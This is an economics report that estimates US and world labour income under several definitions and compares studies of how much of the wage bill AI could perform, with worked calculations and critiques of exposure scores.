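So $18 trillion overstated labour income in early 2025 by about $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion, or 6% to 8%. Growth in pay has since closed most of the gap. Adding 54% of proprietors' income to compensation for the third quarter of 2026 gives about $17.6 trillion, even if proprietors' income has not grown since the third quarter of 2025.

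### One set of pay figures, several labour shares

The labour share is pay divided by income or output, so it depends on how the numerator and denominator are defined. The Federal Reserve's *Total Economy* (2026) supplies most of the figures for the third quarter of 2025.

| Pay | Divided by | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | GDP | 41.8% |
| Compensation | GDP | 50.7% |
| Compensation | GDI | 51.4% |
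| Compensation + 54% of proprietors' income | GDI | 55.1% |
| Compensation | National income | 61.5% |
| Compensation + all proprietors' income | National income | 69.8% |

The same economy in the same quarter therefore gives shares from 42% to 70%. The two most common official ratios are 10 points apart although they use almost the same pay:

$15,777.5 billion ÷ $30,706.5 billion of GDI ≈ 51.4%

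$15,754.9 billion ÷ $25,613.8 billion of national income ≈ 61.5%

Almost all of the gap between the two ratios comes from the $5,114.1 billion of depreciation, the wear on equipment and buildings, which GDI includes and national income doesn't. The numerators also differ by $23 billion, because the GDI ratio uses pay from US employers and the national income ratio uses pay to US residents.

Depreciation could matter more as AI companies buy more chips and servers, which lose their value within a few years. If AI added $300 billion a year to both output and depreciation, and pay stayed the same, labour's share of GDI would fall from 51.4% to 50.9%, but its share of national income would stay at 61.5%. The extra output would only replace worn-out equipment, so workers would receive the same share of the income available to spend or save. National income is therefore the better denominator for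 comparing workers' income with owners', and GDI is better for measuring how much of what the economy produces goes to pay.

BLS's quarterly labour share covers only the nonfarm business sector, which accounts for about 76% of GDP and excludes government, non-profit organisations, farms and owner-occupied homes. It includes estimated pay for the self-employed. Excluding government and non-profits lowers the share, since BEA's figures for 2024 imply that compensation was about 80% of their output. Excluding owner-occupied homes raises it, because they contributed most of the $2.1 trillion of output that BEA attributes to households, and little of their output is compensation.

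The measure stood at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. For a comparison with the table, it can be traced back to the third quarter of 2025, because the labour share equals pay per unit of output divided by the price of a unit. BLS publishes indexes of both for the whole business sector, farms included:

third quarter of 2025: 122.6 ÷ 127.8 ≈ 0.959

second quarter of 2026: 124.0 ÷ 132.5 ≈ 0.936

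52.8% × 0.959 ÷ 0.936 ≈ 54.1%

So the BLS share was about 54% when compensation was 51.4% of GDI and 61.5% of national income.

Journalists often misstate what the BLS number is a share of. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) calls it a share of national income, although its chart correctly labels it as a share of nonfarm business income. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) makes the same mistake in reporting a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) calls it a share of GDP. The nonfarm business sector produces 76% of GDP, so 52.8% of its income is only about 40% of GDP. That excludes the pay of teachers, soldiers, many hospital staff and other workers outside the sector.

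The BLS measure has fallen by about 1.3 points since the third quarter of 2025. A reader who mistook the BLS figure for a share of national income would calculate a fall of almost 9 points, because labour's share of national income was 61.5% in that quarter.

The official share of GDI causes similar confusion. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) put it at 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Common Dreams' headline, *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), replaced GDI with GDP, a small error because the two are usually within about 1% of each other. The phrase "All US Workers" is a larger error because the figure leaves out the self-employed. Adding the labour part of their income would raise the share by 3 to 4 points, to above 50%.

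### The total for each question

Compensation slightly understates what an employer saves by handing work to AI, because it excludes costs such as office space and recruitment, which would also fall.

How much a household loses when job benefits end depends on its alternatives. Someone who can join a spouse's health plan may lose little, while someone who has to buy insurance alone may pay more than the employer did. The employer's share of Social Security tax is also part of compensation, but losing it reduces a future pension rather than current income.

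Full automation would replace all labour income but not the whole of proprietors' income, because the return on an owner's equipment would continue.

The last column shows what replacing 5% of pay would mean under each definition, using figures for the third quarter of 2026. The 5% is only an example.

| Question | Total to use | Amount | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would employers save? | Compensation | $16.5 trillion | $825 billion |
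| How much would households lose? | Wages and salaries, plus lost benefits | $13.6 trillion, plus benefits and social insurance that cost employers $2.9 trillion | $680 billion, plus up to about $145 billion at employers' cost |
| How much pay would full automation replace? | Labour income | About $17.6 trillion | $880 billion |

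## Estimating what the whole world's workers earn

Labour income worldwide was about $62 trillion in 2025. No agency counts this money. The estimate comes from multiplying the value of world output by the share that goes to workers:

$118.2 trillion × 52.6% ≈ $62.2 trillion

The output figure is from the *Statistical Appendix* (2026) that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes with its forecasts. The share is from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work.

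A worldwide version of QCEW isn't possible because most workers aren't on a payroll that is reported to a government. The ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025) estimates that 57.8% of the world's workers, more than 2 billion people, are in informal employment, which means that labour law, income tax or social protection does not cover their work. The rate is around 85% in Africa and 12% in Europe and Central Asia. Almost half of all workers are self-employed, so they have no employer to report their pay.

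### How the ILO estimates labour's share

The UN Statistics Division's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) describes the method. For each country, the ILO divides labour income by GDP, taking GDP and the compensation of employees from the national accounts. Like BLS, the ILO has to estimate the labour income of the self-employed, but on a much larger scale. It uses household surveys to see how employees' pay varies with industry, occupation, education and age, then works out what self-employed people with the same characteristics would earn relative to employees.

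Suppose a country has 10 million employees who cost their employers $6,000 a year each, or $60 billion in total, and a GDP of $200 billion. It also has 15 million self-employed people, mostly farmers and street traders. In the surveys, employees with similar jobs and schooling earn 40% of the average, so the ILO would assign each self-employed person $2,400, or $36 billion in total:

employees only: $60 billion ÷ $200 billion = 30%

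with the self-employed: $96 billion ÷ $200 billion = 48%

If the ILO assumed that the self-employed earned as much as the average employee, labour's share of income would be an implausible 75%. Matching the self-employed with employees who have similar characteristics avoids this, but it works less well where few people have a wage job. The employees in a poor farming region may work for a handful of large estates, and their pay may be a poor guide to what a family earns from its own plot. Roger Gomis, who developed the method in *The Global Labour Income Share and Distribution*, found that counting the self-employed affects labour's share very differently across countries.

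The World Inequality Lab (2025) uses a simpler rule, counting 70% of self-employment income as pay for work. If the self-employed in the example made $40 billion, $28 billion would count as pay, and labour's share would be 44% instead of 48%.

Many countries lack the necessary data. The UN Statistics Division lists 91 countries and territories with data for this indicator, while the ILO dataset described in DevelopmentAid's *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* covers 189. The ILO fills the gaps with regressions that predict a country's share from labour market and economic data. It tests the regressions by cross-validation, leaving out some known values and checking how well the regressions predict them.

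The ILO then adds up labour income across all countries and divides it by their combined GDP. Large economies therefore count for more, and a bad estimate for one of them can distort the result more than bad estimates for dozens of small ones. Measured GDP may also be too low where much of the economy is informal, which would make total labour income too low as well.

According to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024), workers received 52.9% of world output in 2019 and 52.3% in each year from 2022 to 2024. The 2025 edition raised the 2024 figure to 52.4%. The latest estimate, in the UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities*, is 52.6% for 2025. The ILO partly projects the most recent years from wage data, IMF figures for growth and inflation, and the national accounts of mostly rich countries, so those estimates could still change.

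Past revisions to the ILO's estimates of labor's share of world output have been larger than the share's changes from year to year. In 2019 the ILO put the share for 2017 at 51.4%. Its current estimates are 53.0% for 2015 and 52.9% for 2019, so its figure for 2017 is now probably about 1.5 points higher. Applied to 2025 output, that difference is $1.8 trillion, so the estimate of the world's total pay is reliable to within a few trillion dollars at best.

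### The test of $60 trillion

Barnett and colleagues gave their figure of around $60 trillion in April 2025. The matching totals at market exchange rates, which are the rates at which people actually trade currencies, are:

2024: $111.6 trillion × 52.4% ≈ $58.5 trillion

2025: $118.2 trillion × 52.6% ≈ $62.2 trillion

Their figure lies between the two, so it was about right, and it is more accurate than their $18 trillion for the United States. The US figure is about 60% of output, and the same share would have given $67 trillion for the world in 2024, so they probably used a different percentage for the world.

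The total has kept growing. The IMF's April 2026 projection for this year's output is $126.3 trillion, which would put labour income at about $66 trillion if labour's share of output has not changed. Six months earlier, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) projected $123.6 trillion for the same year. The revision adds $1.4 trillion to the estimate of world pay. Such revisions can come from exchange rates, prices or new data from individual countries, and need not mean that anyone's pay has risen.

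### Why another total is $111 trillion

Market exchange rates make output in poor countries look small because many things are cheaper there. Suppose a haircut costs $30 in Chicago and the equivalent of $5 in Hanoi. At market rates, the Hanoi barber adds $5 to world output for the same work that adds $30 in Chicago. Purchasing power parity (PPP) corrects for this by valuing what people produce at a common set of prices, so both haircuts count as $30.

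At PPP, the IMF puts world output in 2025 at $210.3 trillion:

$210.3 trillion × 52.6% ≈ $110.6 trillion

This is $48 trillion more than the total at market rates, for the same workers, hours and output. The choice between market rates and PPP can also change which economy is the largest. In Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026), which uses IMF data, US output this year is $11.2 trillion larger than China's at market rates and $11.7 trillion smaller at PPP.

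Market exchange rates are the right choice for estimating what AI companies could earn. If a firm in Hanoi replaces a clerk who costs it the equivalent of $4,000 a year, it can pay an AI company up to $4,000, regardless of what that sum buys locally. The AI company also has to pay for chips, which sell at world prices. PPP is better for questions about living standards, because the $4,000 that the clerk's family would lose buys much more in Hanoi than it would in Chicago. Dividing the two totals by the world's 3.6 billion workers gives an average of about $17,300 each at market rates and $30,700 at PPP. Both averages combine very unequal incomes.

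The two bases are easy to mix up in the ILO's best-known figure about labour's share. Its 2024 report estimated that workers earned $2.4 trillion less that year than they would have if the share had not fallen by 1.6 points since 2004. Dividing one number by the other shows what world output the ILO must have used:

$2.4 trillion ÷ 0.016 = $150 trillion

That matches neither of the IMF's totals for 2024, which are $111.6 trillion at market rates and $197.8 trillion at PPP, because the ILO used "constant PPP", meaning price-adjusted dollars of some earlier year, probably 2017. The IMF puts world output in 2017 at $124.7 trillion at PPP, and real growth of about 23% by 2024 brings this to $153 trillion. Rounding in the ILO's two numbers easily explains the remaining difference.

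In 2024 dollars at market exchange rates, the shortfall is about $1.8 trillion (1.6% of $111.6 trillion), so comparing the $2.4 trillion with AI companies' revenue would overstate the shortfall by a third. The ILO's 2025 report estimates a shortfall of $1 trillion, or about $290 per worker, from a fall of 0.6 points since 2014. This implies world output of roughly $170 trillion, so the ILO seems to have moved to a later base year, and the two reports' dollar amounts are not directly comparable.

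Neither shortfall means that pay fell. In UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024), Steven Kapsos of the ILO says that output per hour grew by 58% between 2004 and 2024, while labour income per hour grew by 53%.

### Where the money goes

US workers received about $16.9 trillion, counting compensation and 54% of proprietors' income in the third quarter of 2025. That is 27% of the world's labour income at market exchange rates, though the US has fewer than 5% of the world's workers.

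The part that goes to other rich countries can be worked out from the IMF's growth rates. In 2025, output grew by 1.9% in the 43 economies that the IMF classes as advanced, by 4.4% in the rest of the world, and by 2.9% in the world as a whole at market rates. World growth is an average of the two groups' growth, weighted by their size, so if *w* is the advanced economies' share of world output:

1.9*w* + 4.4 × (1 − *w*) = 2.9, so *w* = 60%

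With the IMF's PPP figure for world growth, 3.4%, the same calculation gives 40%. The rates are rounded, so both results could be off by a few points, but the 2024 figures give almost the same results. The table assumes that labour's share of output is the same in both groups.

| Labour income, 2025 | Market rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $17 trillion (27%) | $17 trillion (15%) |
| Other advanced economies | $20 trillion (33%) | $27 trillion (25%) |
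| Rest of the world | $25 trillion (40%) | $66 trillion (60%) |
| World | $62 trillion | $111 trillion |

The US amount is the same in both columns because PPP is based on US prices. If labour's share in all advanced economies were 55%, as it is in the United States, the market-rate column would show nearly $2 trillion more for those economies and that much less for the rest of the world.

The $62 trillion includes the income of self-employed people, so it is harder to say how much of it is wages. The self-employed are almost half of the world's workforce, but they tend to live in poorer countries and earn less, so their share of the income must be much smaller than half. If they are 47% of workers and earn half as much as employees on average, they receive 31% of all labour income, or about $19 trillion. If they earn a quarter as much, they receive 18%, or $11 trillion. These earnings ratios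 are only illustrations, but they suggest that employers pay between $43 trillion and $51 trillion of the total. In the United States, the self-employed receive about 7% of labour income.

Pay is also very unequal between individual workers. According to *Just 10 per cent of workers receive nearly half of global pay*, a 2019 ILO announcement reproduced on Seenthis, the best-paid tenth of the world's workers received 48.9% of all pay and the lower-paid half received 6.4%. The lowest-paid fifth, then about 650 million people, received less than 1%.

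### Why low pay weakens the case for replacement

If those percentages still hold and refer to price-adjusted income, the lower-paid half of the world's workers earn an average of about $3,900 a year at PPP. Outside the advanced economies, a dollar of output at market rates is worth about $2.70 at PPP, so $3,900 at PPP is only about $1,500 at market rates, which is the money an AI company could collect. The poorest earn far less. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* estimates that 284 million workers live on less than $3 a day.

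Employers save less by replacing low-paid workers with AI, because the AI doesn't get cheaper when the worker's pay is lower. Suppose an AI system can do one person's job for $10,000 a year, including the cost of having people check its work. This price is invented, and the true cost will differ from job to job. Replacing an average US employee, who costs about $95,500 a year, would save $85,500. The average worker outside the United States earns about $13,000, so the saving there would be $3,000, which might not cover the cost of reorganising the work. Replacing someone who earns $1,500 would cost the employer an extra $8,500 a year.

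At a lower price of $1,000 a year, the same system would cost less than any of the three workers, and many AI services are already priced below that. But the employer would save only $500 a year on the lowest-paid worker, and the AI company would have to leave the employer part of that saving to make a sale.

How much pay AI could replace also depends on the kind of work. In low-income countries, 65.5% of workers are in farming, forestry, fishing or elementary occupations such as cleaning and labouring, according to the ILO's 2025 report, compared with about 12% in high-income countries. Software alone can't harvest cassava, and a robot able to do it would have to compete with very low wages. In high-income countries, 44.3% of workers are managers, professionals or technicians, who more often work on computers and are paid more.

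For most work outside the rich countries, employers have less to gain from replacing people because wages are low, so the $25 trillion earned there is probably the hardest part of the world's pay for AI companies to win. Call centres and other offices that serve foreign customers are an exception. Their staff earn far less than their counterparts in rich countries, but they work by phone and computer, so an AI system can replace them without a robot and serve many customers at little extra cost. A country that depends on such exports could lose a lot of income even though its wages are low.

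## How much of the wage bill AI could do

Estimates of the US pay that goes to work AI could do range from $1.2 trillion to $6.4 trillion a year. They start from nearly the same wage total, so most of the gap comes from how researchers judge what AI can do. Both the lowest and highest estimates measure exposure, which counts work AI could do whether or not any employer uses AI to do it.

### From task scores to dollars

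Most estimates draw on O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills in about 900 occupations. Researchers score each task by how much of it AI could do. They then average the scores within an occupation, ideally giving more weight to tasks that take more time, and multiply by the occupation's pay:

exposed pay = exposed share of the occupation's work × jobs × average pay

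Adding up all occupations and dividing by total pay gives the exposed share of the wage bill.

Suppose an economy has a million bookkeepers who earn $50,000 each and a million warehouse workers who earn $40,000. The bookkeepers spend 40% of their time entering invoices, which AI can do completely, and 30% writing reports, which AI can half do. The other 30% goes equally to phone calls and filing paper, which AI can't do at all:

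(40% × 1) + (30% × 0.5) + (30% × 0) = 55%

So $27.5 billion of the bookkeepers' $50 billion in pay is exposed. If AI can do a tenth of the warehouse work, that adds $4 billion, for a total of $31.5 billion, or 35% of the two groups' combined pay of $90 billion.

One could also accurately describe the same economy by saying that the average job is 32.5% exposed, or that half of all jobs are more than 50% exposed. Exposure also depends on how tasks are weighted. If the researchers had no data on how long each task takes and counted the bookkeepers' four tasks equally, the exposure of bookkeeping would drop from 55% to 37.5%.

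The most widely used scores of how exposed work is to AI come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI. A task counts as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). By that test, 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have at least half. Someone who spends 20 hours a week on exposed tasks may still need 10 hours for them, but estimates of exposed pay usually include the pay for all 20.

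### What the main estimates include

The $1.2 trillion estimate comes from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project of MIT and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The researchers catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools already on offer and used a language model to identify the job skills each tool can perform, with people reviewing the matches. After weighting the skills by importance and the occupations by jobs and pay, they found that AI, excluding robots, could perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages.

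For technology jobs alone, where AI use is already visible, the figure is 2.2%, or $211 billion across 1.9 million workers. That is about $111,000 per worker, roughly a full salary in those jobs, so the 1.9 million may be the number of whole jobs the exposed work adds up to rather than the number of people who do some of it.

The 11.7% does not depend on any simulated adoption of AI, which the team left for later work, although the paper describes a simulation of 151 million workers on a supercomputer. The team checked the index for technology jobs against where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. When they divided the states into three groups by each measure, 69% of states fell in the same group both times, compared with about a third expected by chance. That is decent evidence for the 2.2%, but it doesn't test the much larger exposure in offices, finance and professional services.

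In *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) at the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm, estimated a share almost five times as large. They split about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities and compared the abilities each activity requires with what technology can do, including in laboratory demonstrations. They concluded that software could do 44% of US work hours and robots another 13%, for a total of 57%. They valued this work at $6.4 trillion a year at 2024 wages.

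McKinsey's better-known figure of $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 also accounts for the pace of adoption. It assumes that employers will have automated 27% of today's work hours by then, halfway between a fast and a slow scenario. The share ranges from 20% in healthcare to 31% in manufacturing. McKinsey attributes $1.4 trillion of the total to recent advances in generative AI and $1.5 trillion to older capabilities such as traditional machine learning.

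The $2.9 trillion of "economic value" is the wages for the automated hours, before subtracting the cost of the technology or adding the value of anything people do with the time they save.

Leaving out robots narrows the gap between the two studies only a little, since 44% is still nearly four times 11.7%. The main remaining difference is probably the standard of proof. The McKinsey team accepts a laboratory demonstration, while Chopra and colleagues require a tool that someone can already use at work, so they miss what the newest models can do before anyone builds a product around them. But they also assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to every other, which probably makes their figure too high.

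In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Wharton Budget Model, used a different set of scores from Eloundou and colleagues. These scores sort tasks by how much of each one AI could complete to a high standard. He found that AI could do all the work in only about 1% of jobs, between 90% and 99% of it in more than a quarter, and none of it in 29%. After weighting by pay, he estimated that AI could do work that accounts for 40% of labour income.

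Exposure in Arnon's data averages 75.5% in office and administrative support, 62.6% in computer and mathematical jobs, and 2.6% in building cleaning. It rises with pay until about the 80th to 90th percentile and then falls, because the best-paid occupations include executives and medical specialists, whose jobs are less exposed. Arnon averages over each occupation's tasks rather than its hours, so an occupation's score could be quite inaccurate if a few tasks fill most of the day.

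In 2025 the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that AI could bring the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed US firms, a net benefit of $920 billion a year. This figure can't be converted into a share of US pay because it includes extra revenue as well as lower costs, and many of these companies have staff abroad.

The table compares the other estimates. Arnon gives no dollar figure for exposed pay, so the amount in his row is 40% of the wage total in BLS's occupational survey.

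| Estimate | What it counts | Share | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chopra and colleagues, technology jobs | Skills that existing AI tools can perform | 2.2% of pay | $211 billion |
| Chopra and colleagues, full index | Skills that existing AI tools can perform | 11.7% of pay | $1.2 trillion |
| Yee and colleagues, 2030 | Hours employers might automate by then | 27% of hours | $2.9 trillion |
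| Arnon | Work that generative AI could do | 40% of pay | About $4.2 trillion |
| Yee and colleagues, full potential | Hours that software and robots could do | 57% of hours | $6.4 trillion |

### The wage total behind the percentages

Dividing the dollars by the percentage shows which wage total each team used:

$1.2 trillion ÷ 11.7% ≈ $10.3 trillion

$2.9 trillion ÷ 27% ≈ $10.7 trillion

Official wages and salaries for 2024 were $12.4 trillion, so the Iceberg total is about $2 trillion too low. Nearly all of the gap comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational survey, which exposure studies use for pay by occupation. The survey's total is $10.5 trillion because it leaves out overtime, most bonuses, and groups such as the armed forces. The other $0.2 trillion may be due to rounding, since Iceberg's rounded figure of $1.2 trillion is consistent with a total between $9.8 trillion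 and $10.7 trillion.

Chopra and colleagues also value the US labour market at $9.4 trillion, which doesn't fit their main result, because 11.7% of $9.4 trillion is only $1.1 trillion. Their appendix suggests two reasons for the lower total. First, they use median pay. If three analysts earn $60,000, $70,000 and $140,000, three times the median is $210,000, but their employer pays $270,000. Second, they count about 134 million wage and salary workers, while the survey had 154.2 million jobs in May 2024, according to Salary by Occupation's *U.S. Salary Data, By the Numbers*.

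The simulation's 151 million workers come from a Census Bureau household survey, which the team used for workers' locations and industries. Multiplying 151 million by the occupational survey's average wage of about $67,900 gives $10.3 trillion, so the main result may combine the household survey's headcount with pay from the occupational survey, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

McKinsey's total is a little above $10.5 trillion, probably because its percentages are of hours, not pay. If the hours that machines could take over are paid better than average, 27% of hours accounts for more than 27% of pay.

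The Iceberg estimate would rise to about $1.45 trillion if the 11.7% were applied to the full $12.4 trillion, and to about $1.76 trillion if it were applied to the $15.0 trillion of total compensation. Both figures assume that the pay Iceberg leaves out is as exposed as the pay it counts. Bonuses are probably more exposed, because they go disproportionately to people in finance and management, and military pay is probably less exposed.

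The gap is as wide as before in the newest survey data. The average wage in May 2025 was $69,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Wagedex's *Average Salary in the U.S* lists 155.5 million jobs, so total wages were $10.8 trillion, compared with official wages of $13.0 trillion for the year.

### Acemoglu's calculation and what has changed

Exposed pay is far more than employers would save. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu worked out how much AI would raise total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital. Arnon sets out the formula, which multiplies four numbers:

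productivity gain = exposed share × share of exposed work worth automating × saving on labour costs × labour's share of the cost of that work

Acemoglu took about 20% for the exposed share and 23% for the part worth automating. He assumed that AI would cut labour costs by about a quarter where employers used it, and that labour made up 57% of the costs of exposed work:

20% × 23% × 25% × 57% ≈ 0.7%

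Many people cited the estimated gain of 0.7% over ten years as a reason to expect little from AI. Newer work has challenged three of the four inputs to that estimate.

Arnon estimates the exposed share at 40%, double Acemoglu's 20%, although both start from the same scores by Eloundou and colleagues. Eloundou and colleagues gave a score of 0.5 to a middle category of tasks, those of which AI could do 50% to 90%. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the task, and he left the category out. Arnon counts these tasks at 70%, the midpoint of the range. His reading fits the original definition better, so Acemoglu's share was probably too low even for the AI of 2023.

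The 23% estimate of the share worth automating comes from a 2024 study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, meaning systems that interpret images. Those systems often need costly custom work for each use, while one language model can do many kinds of office work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) does not limit its estimate to work worth automating, because it assumes that running a model costs almost nothing compared with professional wages. That assumption leaves out the cost of checking the output and reorganising the work.

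*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) provides some evidence on running costs by comparing the value of AI output with the money and energy spent on it. In one comparison, AI systems produced work worth $93 for about $8, counting a task as done if the AI succeeded in at least one of four attempts. Under stricter rules, the net value turned negative compared with an expert already using AI.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* found in experiments that people using AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, so tasks took them about 45% less time. Each year of model progress cut the time by a further 8%. The participants did consulting, data analysis and management tasks, which language models are good at, so the result may not apply to the rest of the work exposed to AI.

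The 2026 measurements in *Joules-to-GDP* show that the saving depends mainly on whether AI assists an expert or does the task by itself. Experts who used AI as an assistant saved 23% of their time, which is close to Acemoglu's figure, but the margin of error included no saving. When an AI system did the task by itself, the saving was 87%.

Reliability explains part of the difference. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on real professional tasks, models an expert who tries the AI first, checks the result, and does the job by hand if the AI's work isn't good enough. Suppose a job takes seven hours by hand, and requesting and checking the AI's work takes one hour. If half the attempts fail, the expert spends an average of 4.5 hours and saves 36%. If only a tenth fail, the average is 1.7 hours and the saving is 76%.

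The next table changes Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, then all three together.

| Change | Productivity gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| Exposed share 40% instead of 20% | 1.3% |
| Labour saving 45% instead of 25% | 1.2% |
| Labour saving 87% instead of 25% | 2.3% |
| All exposed work worth automating instead of 23% | 2.9% |
| 40% exposed, all of it worth automating, 87% saving | 20% |

The last row assumes that AI could do all exposed work as well as it did the tasks in the experiment, and that handing the work over costs nothing, so it is not a forecast. The result depends heavily on the 23%, which is the input with the weakest evidence for language models. Arnon starts from the same figure, assumes that it will grow, and projects that AI will raise productivity by 1.5% by 2035.

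Applied to pay, Arnon's inputs give a much smaller number than his exposed share suggests:

$10.5 trillion × 40% × 23% × 25% ≈ $240 billion a year

That is about 2% of official wages. Some of it might be pay that stops, and some might be time that workers use for other things.

### Where people use AI now

Records of actual use show a different pattern from the exposure scores. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which classifies conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved, found that use was heavy in coding and data analysis but lagged in tasks that depend on information scattered around an organisation or on complicated regulations.

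The gap between exposure to AI and time saved by it is widest for clerical work. Office and administrative support is the most exposed group in Arnon's data. But in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) analyze Claude conversations from February 2026 and estimate that US clerical workers account for only 5% of the time AI saves, although they hold 8% of jobs. Professionals, including software developers, hold 23% of jobs and account for 84% of the time saved.

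Between January 2025 and February 2026, the share of Claude conversations about software and mathematical work fell by almost five percentage points, while the shares for education, sales and office work rose. These figures cover one company's chatbot and leave out the AI that businesses build into their own software, so they could miss an employer that has automated its invoices that way.

Yee and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly 90% of companies had invested in AI but fewer than 40% reported measurable gains. They suggest that many companies were still running trials or had added AI to single tasks without reorganising the work.

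### How time saved becomes $2.7 trillion

Fan and Nguyen's paper, which the IMF published as a working paper in July 2026, values the time that AI already saves at $2.7 trillion a year. The figure covers 86 countries and equals 3.4% of their combined GDP. The formula is:

value of time saved = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Fan and Nguyen assume 200 million Claude conversations a week. They start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly users and assume that half of them are active on any given day and have three conversations each. They also assume that Claude has a quarter of the market for professional use, which gives 800 million conversations a week across all AI services.

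Anthropic matches each conversation in its data to an O\*NET task. Claude estimates how long the task would take a person with and without AI, and the difference counts as time saved.

**Wages.** Each hour is worth the average pay in the matching occupation in the user's country.

For one software task, modifying existing programs, their worked example uses US pay:

800 million × 4.276% of conversations ≈ 34.2 million a week

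34.2 million × 3.24 hours saved ≈ 110.8 million hours

110.8 million × $50.89 an hour ≈ $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year

The total is uncertain mainly because nobody outside the companies knows the number of conversations. With other assumptions about Claude's use and market share, Fan and Nguyen get totals from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Varying the hours saved within Claude's own margins of error gives a range of only $2.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion, but that range doesn't account for any general tendency of Claude to overestimate how much time it saves.

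Dividing the total by the number of users suggests that it is too high. If Claude's 18.9 million users are a quarter of the market, there are about 76 million users altogether:

$2.7 trillion ÷ 76 million ≈ $36,000 per user per year

That is about half the average US salary, for people who in many cases use a chatbot a few times a week and live in countries where pay is lower. Part of the problem may be that the method treats almost every conversation as paid work, with only about 4% of classified conversations counted as unrelated to any occupation. Help with coursework, for example, is classified under education jobs and credited with saving 2.5 hours, although the person asking may often be an unpaid student.

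Even an accurate total would not measure how much pay workers lose. Workers who finish a report two hours early still receive their salaries, and may use the time for other work or go home. A small business owner who asks AI for a press release might never have hired anyone to write it, in which case no worker loses pay. Fan and Nguyen say their measure leaves out job losses and falling wages.

The total is also far above what AI companies earn, because customers pay a subscription or usage fee that has little to do with the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work. In a footnote, Fan and Nguyen apply the same method to businesses that connect to Claude through their own software, which the $2.7 trillion leaves out, and get about $1.1 trillion of time saved. They derive the amount of use from about $10.5 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the company received about one cent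 for each dollar of time saved.

Their growth figures should be treated with similar caution. The estimated value rose from $1.2 trillion in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026, mostly because they estimate that the number of conversations almost doubled. They infer this increase from visits to Claude's website, assuming that Claude's market share stayed the same. If Claude was winning users from its competitors, total AI use grew more slowly than they estimate.

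### Objections to exposure scores

Lund and colleagues, who work at Cohere Labs, the research arm of an AI company, argue that policymakers rely too much on the 2023 scores. One reason they give is that Eloundou and colleagues rated what GPT-4 could do, and many studies still use those ratings although models have improved a great deal since.

The estimate depends on which model does the rating, so repeating the exercise with newer models doesn't settle the question. Lund and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yin and colleagues that gave the original instructions to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between raters. If one rater put exposure at 15%, another could put it at 54%. On a wage total of $10.5 trillion, those shares are $1.6 trillion and $5.7 trillion.

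In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) tried to produce scores that wouldn't go out of date as models improve. Schaal scored 19,000 tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate whatever current models can do, such as how much training data exists and how much the task depends on know-how that people can't put into words. The results look more reassuring, since the scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 ones and the reasoning models that rated the tasks agreed with one another at above 0.8.

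The two findings are compatible because a correlation measures whether raters rank jobs similarly, not whether they give them similar scores. One rater could give every job three times the score another does, and the two would still rank the jobs identically. Exposure scores are therefore more reliable for deciding which occupations to watch than for estimating a total in dollars. The ranking is not fully reliable either. Yin and colleagues found the largest disagreements over supervisors and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

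A second objection is that the scores leave out the cost and difficulty of adoption. Lund and colleagues point to work that tests AI on whole assignments instead of rating descriptions of tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, the best AI agents of 2025 completed 2.5% to an acceptable standard. Models have improved since then, and researchers can rerun the test to measure how much. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 workers which of 844 tasks they wanted AI to take over, and found some that AI could do but workers wanted to keep. These preferences could slow adoption where workers have a say in how the work is done, though an employer under pressure to cut costs may ignore them.

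The third objection is to treating a job as a list of separate tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if this is a poor description of how people work, much of their analysis would fail. Demirer and colleagues replaced the list with a sequence of steps in which AI is most useful when it can do several in a row. Suppose an insurance claim goes through five equally long steps and AI can do three of them, so the job is 60% exposed. If AI does the first three, a person takes over once, after the third step. If it does the first, third and fifth, the file changes hands four times, and a person has to keep rereading it and checking the AI's work. The second arrangement might save nothing, but both get the same task-based score.

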